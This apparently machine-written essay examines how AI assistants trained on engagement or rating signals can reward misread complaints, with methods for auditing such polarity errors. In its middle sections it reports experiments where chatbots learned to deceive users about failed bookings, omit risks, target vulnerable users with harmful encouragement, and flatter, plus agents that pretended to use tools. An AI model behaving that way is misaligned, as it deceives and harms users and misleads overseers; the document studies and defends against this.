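If all four are true, the assistant gets worse with each update while its measured success improves. Suppose again that 5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users reply. When 80% of users are satisfied, 10% of answers get a reply. If the developer rewards replies and each update lowers satisfaction by 5 percentage points, then after four updates only 60% of users are satisfied, but the share of answers that get a reply has risen to 15%.

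Nobody has documented this whole loop in an assistant that the public uses. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a related loop, in which agreeable replies bring a person back and draw out sensitive details that the assistant could later exploit. The paper presents this as a mechanism to test and states that existing studies don't establish the complete loop. The evidence for each premise therefore has to come from separate studies.

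### Users say what is wrong

X's formula doesn't account for what a reply says, but an AI assistant's developer can have a language model read a user's reply and count a complaint as negative feedback. OpenAI already uses some complaints this way. It tested a new default model for ChatGPT on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and found 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

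Developers can also ask users to choose between two answers, which prevents a dislike from being recorded as approval. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the newspaper that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to these choices. But early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals barely improved on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. The answer users prefer isn't necessarily more accurate.

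Written feedback is often less informative than the argument assumes. *Feedback by Design* (2026) points out that most of the usable feedback in WildFeedback, the collection of ChatGPT conversations used to train DRIFT, came from short retries and follow-ups. Few users explained in detail what was wrong. Models have had trouble recognising dissatisfaction in messages like these.

Companies may also choose an ambiguous signal when they have clearer ones. For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues tried predicting five user reactions, including a thumbs-down and written feedback, which they regarded as a sign that the response needed improvement. They used only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, because these gave the most consistent results. Better language models wouldn't change this, because the developers had negative signals and decided not to use them.

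### Dissatisfied users can leave

Someone who hates a post on X can argue with its author in front of an audience. A chatbot user has no audience and can easily switch to a rival chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt that ChatGPT was manipulating them with flattery, stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks. At Meta, new users who gave more thumbs-down ratings were less likely to return.

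People rarely leave in the middle of a task. Users of Claude Code, for example, often objected even in sessions that a language model rated as successful. Dissatisfied users may therefore send many of the messages within a conversation but make few of the return visits over the following weeks. If so, using message counts as a reward is more likely to repeat the feeds' error of treating dissatisfaction as approval than using return visits.

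The remaining feedback also becomes skewed when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 70 of 100 users like a flattering assistant and 30 dislike it, and all of them rate it. Its approval is 70%. If 20 of the 30 critics leave, approval rises to 87.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. A company that tracked only ratings, and not how many users it kept, would record an improvement despite losing a fifth of its users.

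Users may also approve of conversations that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

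The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, and these conversations often included expressions of regret. But ratings were above average when people had come to believe something false. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect only the harm that users recognise. Recording a thumbs-up as positive in these cases isn't a polarity error, because the user did approve.

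Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would favour potentially harmful answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial requests designed to invite them. Choosing the answer with the highest reward barely changed the rate of potentially harmful answers. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, neither reproduced the preference in users' ratings nor corrected for it.

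### Training a chatbot to get better ratings

A feed can only choose among posts that already exist, while an assistant writes the text that people react to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on ratings can teach a chatbot to influence the people giving them. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

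| Situation | What led to good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs | Support for the wish | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | No mention of the failure | Claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure about a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks |
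| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training. In the booking case, it raised its ratings by preventing complaints. A user who thinks the booking succeeded has no reason to complain, so even classifying every complaint correctly would not reveal the failure.

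Williams and colleagues then changed the drug-abuse setting and others like it so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the rest appropriate advice. If each user approves only of the kind of answer they prefer, this targeting pleases everyone, while encouraging nobody pleases 98% of users and encouraging everyone pleases 2%. The chatbot identified the vulnerable users from details about their character, and it still targeted them when the researchers removed the descriptions of them as gullible.

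Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this didn't help much even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking case, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead.

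This experiment shows what training can produce when ratings reward manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often real ratings do so. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they describe the setup for risky advice as unrealistic. No real users took part, partly for ethical reasons. The ratings of Claude suggest real users sometimes reward harmful conversations, but they don't show that training on those ratings would produce such extreme behaviour.

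### Later experiments

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a similar idea with audiences instead of individual users. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members, who chose between two versions of each message, and training favoured the version most of them preferred. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in each model's messages, and found increases in nine of the ten combinations of model and content type.

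The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose 189%, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama was the exception. Disinformation in its posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though they also became more popular, so competing for approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Misleading claims appeared in about 2.6% of its pitches, up from 2.3% before training, so they probably explain little of this preference.

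Simulated users are a weakness of all these training experiments. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared them with real people and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models. Real users also tended to try harder to build a relationship when the model did, whereas simulated users consistently tried hard whatever the model did. Simulations may therefore overstate how readily people approve and miss some of the ways a model can influence them.

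*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) avoids this problem by using real participants in the US, the UK and India. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, and measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. These experiments can show whether a model is able to manipulate people, but not whether training on their ratings would teach it to.

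Feedback may also cause harm without any manipulation or misread complaints. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), simulated users either praised a model's answers or expressed harmless preferences about how it should communicate, and they accepted refusals without objection. The paper concludes that a model that keeps learning from such feedback can still become progressively misaligned. If so, correctly recording every reaction as positive or negative wouldn't be enough to make continual training safe.

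An assistant's small habits can also change how often people respond. OpenAI has been reducing "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. The model that Axios described also asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice. A reward for continued conversation would favour teasers and questions, even if nobody designed them to keep people talking. Rewarding Meta's assistant for hearts had the opposite effect, because it learned to say goodbye.

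### Do real users expose the error?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. Their argument depends on a condition they state: "If our reward truly captures what users want", then raising it makes the model better.

That condition did not hold for Bing's bug, BlenderBot's reply signal or the GPT-4o update. The data came from real users in all three cases, but the product measures didn't reveal the problem.

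A second measure can help if it comes from different people. The reward model trained on public conversations strongly favoured the unsuccessful twelfth version of Meta's AI characters. Another, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored that version's answers above the previous version's only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two models' results as a warning, and aim to keep a new version's win rate below 65% on both.

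Companies have corrected some errors in assistants much faster than Facebook corrected the weight of its angry emoji. Facebook took about three years to set that weight to zero, while OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update within about three days. But Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so it could release 14 in three days.

How soon users notice a problem also depends on the task. A programmer can run the code and find a fault in minutes. A traveller wrongly told that a booking succeeded may not find out until they reach the airport, long after rating the conversation. People who accept a false belief may never find out. In the Claude conversations where people appeared to have accepted one, most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

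### What each product counts as success

The risk depends on how a company earns money and what it measures. Subscriptions give it a reason to keep customers, while advertising can make each extra message valuable. Here are three common measures:

| Product and measure | How a poor result could raise the measure | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app, time spent | A user stays to argue or feels guilty about leaving | The user ends the conversation |
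| Coding tool, edits kept | A fault goes unnoticed, or the model attempts only easy edits | The programmer rejects or removes the edit |
| General assistant, return visits | Flattery or an unfinished task brings the user back | The user switches to a rival |

Time spent is most like the engagement measures used in social media feeds, because a user who stays to argue increases it. Edits that a programmer keeps are harder to misread, since few programmers are likely to keep a bad edit out of anger. Return visits fall between the two, because their meaning depends on why people come back.

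Suppose one version of a mental health chatbot helps 60 of 100 people and another helps 40. If 50% of the people who were helped return the next day and 20% of the others do, the better version gets 38 return visits and the worse one gets 32. If people instead return mainly because they still feel bad, and the two rates are reversed, the better version gets 32 return visits and the worse one gets 38. Choosing the version with more return visits would then be a polarity error.

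*SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI updates Ash, its mental health chatbot. The company tests up to three new versions of Ash's instructions at a time and selects mainly by how many people return the next day. It first excludes versions that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. The developers chose return visits over clinical questionnaires because the software records visits automatically, while questionnaires burden users and many people don't complete them.

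They also cite evidence that people who use Ash more show greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire. This supports treating return visits as a good sign, but people who are improving may simply be more willing to continue. The developers argue that they need enough returning users before they can measure longer-term clinical effects. That is a reasonable defence of using return visits for now, but it wouldn't justify relying on them once clinical results were available.

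Companies can use one measure to train a model and another to decide whether to release it. Han and colleagues at Meta found that very long-term signals such as retention could be much harder to predict than heart reactions. Developers therefore have a reason to train on quick reactions and compare finished versions by return visits. They could then use return visits to catch a mistake in the quick signal, unless flattery had raised both.

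Much of the public evidence about OpenAI concerns business targets, not the rewards it uses in training. Its executives wanted 5% more daily users by the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Code Red Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then called for "better use of user signals", according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism interpreted this as an attempt to boost engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. But user signals include complaints, so using them better could also mean fixing more errors.

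After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that the company missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that subscriber losses remained a challenge. Losing users can push a company to improve its answers or to make them more flattering.

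### How far the comparison holds

AI assistants could harm users even if no complaint is ever recorded as a positive reward. *Position* (2026) argues that sycophancy is predictable when training rewards affirmation, because models learn to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing. A frightened person may then take supportive language as confirmation of a delusion. An assistant can also tailor each answer to one person's weaknesses in a private conversation, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. If training rewards such answers, a small group of vulnerable users could suffer serious harm while average satisfaction rises.

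Sceptics can reply that the problem in assistants differs from the one in feeds. The best-documented failures in assistants, such as GPT-4o's flattery and Meta's goodbyes, came from real approval that developers misunderstood or overvalued. An assistant's developer can also read complaints, give more weight to trained annotators and test a new version before release. Severe risks also seem rare. Sharma and colleagues found the most common one, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have nearly 100,000 such cases daily.

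The sceptics have the stronger case about negative feedback being recorded as positive in coding tools and general assistants, provided that developers don't reward messages regardless of what they say. The comparison with feeds is much stronger for companion apps that reward time spent or continued conversation, because a user who writes back to object can add to both, and the objection is then counted as success.

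A general assistant could become more like a feed if its source of income changes. OpenAI argued in 2025 that its goals matched its users' because people who got real help would choose to subscribe. It has since added advertising, which it defends in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* as useful to people close to a decision. If those advertisements appear during conversations, the company may get more chances to show them when a user has to repeat a question.

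## How to detect negative feedback recorded as positive

A developer can check for polarity errors at each stage from the log to the finished product. Checking the logged data and the reward usually takes the least work, because it can catch an error before a model is trained on it. Checks on the trained model and the product come later, but they can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for.

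| Test | Where it looks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sample known complaints | Data | Reasoned proposal, using standard statistics |
| Plant a defect and a complaint | Reward | Reasoned proposal; similar published tests exist for LLM judges |
| Release a worse version to a few users | Product | Published results from Bing and Facebook |
| Compare signals with surveys | Product | Published results from several platforms |
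| Read high-reward outputs and track habits | Trained model | Published examples |
| Audit with volunteers or test accounts | Outside | Published for feedback buttons, a proposal for angry replies |

### Counting complaints that raised the reward

The most direct test starts with complaints, corrections and reports that a person has read and identified as negative. The developer counts how many of them led to a higher reward than the same answer would have earned if the user had done nothing. Those that left the reward unchanged should be counted separately, because ignoring negative feedback is a different fault from recording it as positive and needs a different fix.

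If a rule gives a point for every reply, a single complaint is enough to expose it. The developer needs a larger sample when a language model classifies the replies, because the model may be right about most complaints and wrong about a few. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen complaints is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean result:

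p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Complaints checked, no errors found | True error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | Below 9.5% |
| 100 | Below 3.0% |
| 300 | Below 1.0% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

Three errors in 300 would raise the limit to about 2.6%.

The complaints have to come from a random sample of all follow-up messages. If the developer samples only messages that the classifier labelled negative, the sample will miss the complaints that the classifier mistook for praise. Random sampling makes the test slower. If one follow-up in ten is a complaint, finding 300 means reading about 3,000 messages, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

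The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. If 5% of complaints are in Spanish, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. That would be enough to notice that every Spanish label was reversed, but if all 15 labels were correct, the developer could conclude only that the Spanish error rate is below 18%. Sarcastic complaints may be rarer still. The developer should draw extra complaints for each language, for sarcasm and for sensitive topics, and weight each group by its actual share of complaints when calculating the overall rate.

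This test can't find dissatisfaction that users never express, and readers can misjudge the messages. Two people should read each doubtful message, since even researchers who study feedback often disagree about what counts as a complaint.

### Planting a complaint

A developer can test for this error by writing a complaint and running it through the software that scores real conversations. For example, the developer can take a correct answer with the 2024 sales figures, swap in the 2023 table and add a user's objection. The reward should fall. Repeating the test with praise, silence and an unrelated question in place of the objection shows whether the reward depends on what the user wrote or only on whether they wrote anything.

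| Answer | Scripted follow-up | Correct reward, compared with silence | Reward that counts replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 table | "No, I asked for 2024" | Lower | Higher |
| 2024 table | "Thanks, that's right" | Higher | Higher |
| 2024 table | "What is our office address?" | The same | Higher |

A developer who tested only praise would conclude that the reply-counting reward works.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester needs to know only how the score should move after a known change, not what the right score is. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automated it for LLM judges. An AI agent read what each judge was supposed to measure and proposed changes with a predictable effect. For example, adding belittling remarks to a neutral text shouldn't lower its toxicity score. Another model then checked that each change suited the judge's purpose, that the new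 text contained it and that the predicted effect applied.

Of 133 proposed kinds of test for five judges, 77 passed these checks, and 31 of those 77 (40%) found a fault. One failed case was enough to count as a fault, so 40% is not the judges' failure rate.

The toxicity test allowed the score to stay the same, which would be too lenient for complaints because a reward that ignored them would pass. A complaint should lower the reward by more than its usual random variation, which the developer can measure by scoring identical conversations several times. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a repeat test of this kind for LLM judges, as well as a way to generate examples for every level of a rating scale. A developer could adapt the second method by writing complaints that range from mild to severe and checking that the reward falls further as they get worse.

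Tests written for a particular score may be worth the extra effort. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models using tests of this kind, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels. The correlation was 0.10 for the fixed tests in *Judge Reliability Harness*. However, Ludwick and Hsiao were testing their own method, and the comparison covered only one quality, whether a text is faithful to its source.

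The developer should also plant the defect without the complaint, to find out whether the score falls when nothing points the defect out. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this by adding one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, to medical answers and changing nothing else. A language model then scored both versions against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer won 59.9% of the time on the benchmark with the best result, compared with 50% for guessing.

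Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked best when a criterion covered the exact fact that had changed, and they often missed wrong doses and thresholds. A score based only on the answer could therefore miss the wrong sales year too, which makes the user's correction more valuable.

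Tests can be faulty too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes running sixteen deliberately broken programs through a set of tests to make sure the tests could catch bad code. Two of the tests turned out to require things that the task never had. A developer can check scripted complaints in a similar way by deliberately reversing the sign of the reward. Every test with a complaint or praise should then fail, and any that still passes can't detect a reversed sign.

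Once written, scripted tests run in minutes, so even a company that updates its model every five hours could run them before each release. But scripted complaints are usually clearer than real ones. A one-word complaint like "SHORTER" is harder to interpret than "No, I asked for 2024", so some scripts should use real complaints with the personal details removed.

### Releasing a worse version on purpose

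Even when the reward is correct, the measure a company uses to choose between versions may rise when quality falls. To check the measure, the company can give a few randomly chosen users a version it knows to be worse. If the measure rises, as the number of queries did when a bug made Bing's search results worse, it is a bad guide to quality.

In *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2013) argue for such experiments at Microsoft. They accept that a worse version harms users' experience in the short term, but argue that the long-term benefits and what the company learns justify the harm.

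Testing a slightly worse version can harm more people than testing a much worse one, because a smaller difference takes more users to detect. With the reply rates used earlier (5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied ones), a version that cuts satisfaction from 80% to 60% raises the share of users who reply from 10% to 15%. The company would need about 700 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. A version that cuts satisfaction only to 78% raises the reply rate to 10.5%, and the company would need about 58,000 users in each group. That test would leave roughly 1,150 extra people dissatisfied, compared with about 140 in the first.

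Even so, these users haven't agreed to a worse service. Such a test might be acceptable for film recommendations but would be hard to justify for medical advice.

Companies can often avoid new harm by using old mistakes. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, describe how Bing collected more than 100 past experiments, including some with bugs that had affected users. Experts labelled each one as good or bad for users. Analysts could then test any proposed measure against the labels:

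agreement = max(N₊, N₋) / N

Here N is the number of experiments, N₊ is the number in which the measure changed significantly in the same direction as the label, and N₋ is the number in which it changed significantly in the opposite direction. In 100 experiments, a measure with N₊ = 5 and N₋ = 30 scores 0.30, the same as one with N₊ = 30 and N₋ = 5, so analysts also have to check which of the two counts is larger.

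Queries per user, queries per session and clicks on advertisements matched the labels better when a rise was counted as negative, because users were typically worse off when these measures rose. Sessions per user had the lowest agreement of the measures compared because it rarely changed enough to detect.

A small change to one of Bing's metrics tripled its agreement with the labels. The metric had measured effort as the time until a user's first click. The new version counted only clicks after which the user stayed away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. When the two versions moved significantly in opposite directions, the new one was right.

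Producing the labels takes a lot of work. Labels based only on existing measures would favour those measures, so the experts also considered user studies and feedback. They had picked experiments that were interesting, so Bing encouraged analysts to repeat their checks on a random selection.

Some effects appear only long after a normal test would have ended. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality terms, including those that held back clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that judged the change by the first month's activity would have removed the terms for everyone.

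### Comparing behaviour with what users say

A survey can establish whether the user was satisfied, which the log doesn't record and more engagement data can't show. Milli and colleagues didn't use engagement to evaluate their model of what Twitter users value, because engagement figures can't establish whether engagement is a good measure of value.

Five of the seven platforms at the expert workshop mentioned earlier were already using surveys about individual posts, Cunningham and colleagues report. The platform chooses who receives a survey, so it can ask about a random sample of posts. Feedback through buttons and reports comes only from people who choose to use them, and on most platforms, a few percent of users at most adjust their feeds with controls other than following accounts.

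Predicted survey answers are a weak substitute for real ones. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Predictions could also be better for some subjects, such as cats, than for others, such as politics. Developers should therefore use real answers to check the sign of a signal.

The wording of a survey question also affects the results. Participants had found that answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differed significantly, and on five-point scales most respondents chose 4 or 5. For a chatbot, "Did this answer give you what you asked for?" is probably more useful than a general question about satisfaction. Facebook found that questions about its service as a whole were often too noisy to guide everyday decisions.

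Rare negative signals can still be informative. In a 2022 analysis, people used Facebook's negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as its positive ones. Yet when Facebook predicted dislikes from light negative feedback, such as closing a post, and added the predictions to its ranking, the share of posts that people considered worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. But some users report posts to hurt an opponent, so platforms may limit how much influence reports have.

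Platforms can also compare feedback with return visits. Meta checked hearts by looking at whether new users came back. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term use, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok corrects for this. TikTok shows surveys in its feed that ask whether people liked a video or found it inappropriate. One model predicts the chance q that a user will answer, and each answer then counts as 1/q answers:

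corrected problem rate = (sum of 1/q over people who reported a problem) / (sum of 1/q over everyone who answered)

Suppose TikTok surveys 500 keen users and 500 reluctant ones about a problem that bothers 10% of the keen users and 40% of the reluctant ones. If 20% of the keen users answer, TikTok receives 100 answers from them, 10 of which mention the problem. If 2% of the reluctant users answer, it receives 10 answers, 4 of which mention the problem. The uncorrected rate is 14 in 110, or 13%. The correction counts each keen answer as 5 and each reluctant answer as 50, which gives 250 in 1,000, the true rate of 25%.

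The correction improved TikTok's predictions for users who rarely answer surveys. In A/B tests of the correction, the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. Reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% after TikTok launched its survey model, which is reassuring because the model's labels came from surveys, not from reports or dislikes.

Yu and colleagues warn that some people may answer at random. In the example, the correction makes this problem worse, because one random answer from a reluctant user counts as much as ten answers from keen users. The correction also can't fully account for people who answer only because a particular video annoyed them, unless the model can predict their annoyance.

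### Reading what the model has learned

Comparing a trained model's highest-reward answers with its typical ones can reveal errors that the other tests weren't designed to find. One version of this test generates 64 answers to each of 100 ordinary requests, and a person reads the highest-reward answer to each request beside a typical one. If the highest-reward answers share a feature that the requests didn't call for, the reward probably has a fault. Meta's high-scoring reply that included both hello and goodbye is an example. The test takes a few hours, but it only works if the reader recognises the feature as odd.

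*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a more exhaustive version. It uses each of ten open reward models to rank every possible one-token answer to a prompt, so that a person can inspect both ends of the list. The bottom is as useful as the top for finding polarity errors, because clear and correct answers shouldn't be there. The method is impractical for longer answers, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers.

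Developers can also count how often a habit appears before and after each update, as Cursor did when it noticed that Composer was making fewer edits. Giving both versions the same requests ensures that a change comes from the model and not from its users. A sample of 1,000 answers would probably have been enough to detect the extra goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from hearts, but only if developers had thought to count goodbyes.

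Before a release, experienced testers can look for habits in the model that no one is measuring. OpenAI calls such tests "vibe checks" and describes them as a way to catch what automated tests and A/B tests might miss (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its testers' doubts about GPT-4o were right, so a company should decide in advance how serious a doubt must be to delay a release.

A strange habit in a model can have more than one cause. Flattery, for example, could come from sincere thumbs-up ratings or from complaints that were recorded as praise, so the developer has to check the log to see which reactions the system rewarded.

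### Testing from outside the company

Outsiders can't see a company's logs or reward signal, but they can compare what users do with what the system then shows them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes the usual steps of such an audit. Researchers choose a question, design user profiles and sequences of actions, collect what the system recommends, and analyse the differences. They can use the results to check the audit reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from very large platforms.

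Some audits use automated test accounts, as the TikTok experiments did. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) applies the same method to YouTube. But audits have covered few platforms, mostly in English and in Western countries, and their simulated users are often too simple.

Tests with volunteers are more realistic, but their results are harder to compare. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* tested YouTube's feedback buttons using data from 22,722 volunteers. According to Engadget, the buttons prevented between 11% ("not interested") and 43% ("don't recommend channel") of unwanted recommendations.

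Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also used volunteers' own X feeds to build their value-based feeds. Across 188 value-based feeds, the average Kendall correlation with X's order was 0.06, so the two orders agreed on only about 53% of pairs of posts. This doesn't show whether misread replies caused the difference.

Researchers could use two identical test accounts to check whether a platform treats angry replies as interest. Both accounts would receive the same political posts, but one would reply angrily while the other scrolled past. If the first account then received more posts of the same kind than the second, the platform would be treating the angry replies as interest. The researchers could write the posts themselves to avoid bothering real people. Kaplan and colleagues point out that even when an audit detects a response to feedback, the response may be smaller than users expect.

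The same test would work less well on a chatbot. Complaints may affect a shared model only after its next round of training, along with millions of other reactions, so an outsider couldn't trace a change to any one complaint.

### Why an LLM judge can't be the only check

Auditing a million replies with a language model costs far less than paying people to read them, but the model may make the same mistakes as the system it is checking. Suppose the model that calculates the reward mistakes 10% of complaints for praise. If the same model audits the log, it will probably misread those complaints again and find no errors. A different reader who also misreads 10% of complaints, but whose mistakes are independent of the model's, would still find about 90% of the errors.

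Choosing a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *EngTrace* (2025) tested judges on solutions to engineering problems. The scores hardly changed after removing the judge from the same family as the model that wrote a solution, so favouritism wasn't a serious problem. However, for every model tested except one, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it assessed. The judges agreed with each other partly because they missed the same errors.

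Judges can also accept a claim of success when the task wasn't done. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports 143 positive scores that the evidence didn't support, many of them for AI agents that were stuck in a loop or had only pretended to use a tool. A second language model found these cases by reading the full record of what the agent had done. It reviewed only positive scores that met preset rules, so there could be more errors. A similar judge might accept "Your table is now correct" as proof that a chatbot had fixed the year.

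Giving the judge access to outside sources helps, but it also causes false alarms. Farrow and colleagues checked each claim against search results when the rubric scores tied. This flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and they couldn't tell how many of those claims were wrong.

The language model can search the log for likely errors, and people can then decide whether each one is real. People should also read a random sample of the messages the model didn't flag, because any errors it missed will be among them.

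### A worked audit

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about small firms' accounts. Users send 40,000 follow-up messages a month. A classifier uses each message to score the previous answer: +1 if the user seems pleased, −1 if displeased and 0 otherwise. An answer with no follow-up also gets 0. The company trains the chatbot on these scores and chooses between versions by the number of messages per conversation. The figures in this example are invented.

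**Complaint sample.** Staff read 3,000 random follow-ups and find 300 complaints. The classifier gave −1 to 264 of them, 0 to 27 and +1 to 9. The polarity error rate is 3% (95% confidence interval about 1.4% to 5.6%), which amounts to around 120 errors a month. Language and topic make no clear difference, but seven of the nine errors begin with "Thanks", as in "Thanks, but this is 2023". Only 20 of the 300 complaints begin that way, so the error rate is 35% for these and under 1% for the rest.

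Developers confirm the pattern by planting complaints. They prepare 50 pairs of answers, each with one right year and one wrong year, and attach scripted messages.

| Answer | Follow-up | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Average reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong year | "No, I asked for 2024" | 0 | 3 | 47 | −0.94 |
| Wrong year | "Thanks, but I asked for 2024" | 17 | 6 | 27 | −0.20 |
| Right year | "Thanks, that's what I needed" | 48 | 2 | 0 | +0.96 |
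| Right year | "What is our office address?" | 1 | 49 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Either | None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward for a polite complaint is negative, so the classifier would pass a test that checked only averages. Counting individual cases shows that it rewards about a third of the wrong answers when the user is polite.

The company can check its measures by testing a version it knows is worse. For a week, it gives 1,000 random users an older model that makes more mistakes, excluding questions about tax deadlines, where an error could cost someone money. It compares one conversation per user with 1,000 conversations on the current model. The average reward falls, as it should, but the number of messages per conversation rises from 4.0 to 4.6. If the standard deviation is 4, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.35. The message count, which the company has been using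 as a measure, therefore favours worse versions.

**Survey.** The company asks 20,000 random users whether the answer gave them what they had asked for, and 1,000 respond. Of the 800 who say yes, 280 (35%) had sent another message. Of the 200 who say no, 120 (60%) had. The likelihood ratio is 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, so sending another message is evidence that the user didn't get what they had asked for. This agrees with the result for the worse version.

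The low response rate doesn't necessarily invalidate this result. If dissatisfied people are more likely to respond whether or not they sent another message, the survey will overstate how many there are, but the two percentages will stay the same. The result could reverse, however, if dissatisfied people who closed the window rarely saw the survey. With 200 more of them, only 120 of 400 dissatisfied users (30%) would have sent another message. The company therefore also surveys a random sample of people who had left, the next time they open the chatbot. After it adjusts for the missing people, dissatisfied users are still more likely to have sent another message (55% versus 34%).

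The company stops choosing versions by message count and rewrites the classifier's instructions so that an opening "thanks" doesn't decide the label. To check the repair, staff collect 300 new complaints that begin with "Thanks" by searching for messages that begin with the word. If a quarter of these messages are complaints, staff need to read about 1,200 of them. With a random sample, they would have to read about 45,000 follow-ups, more than the company receives in a month. Finding no errors in the 300 complaints would put the classifier's error rate on polite complaints below 1%.
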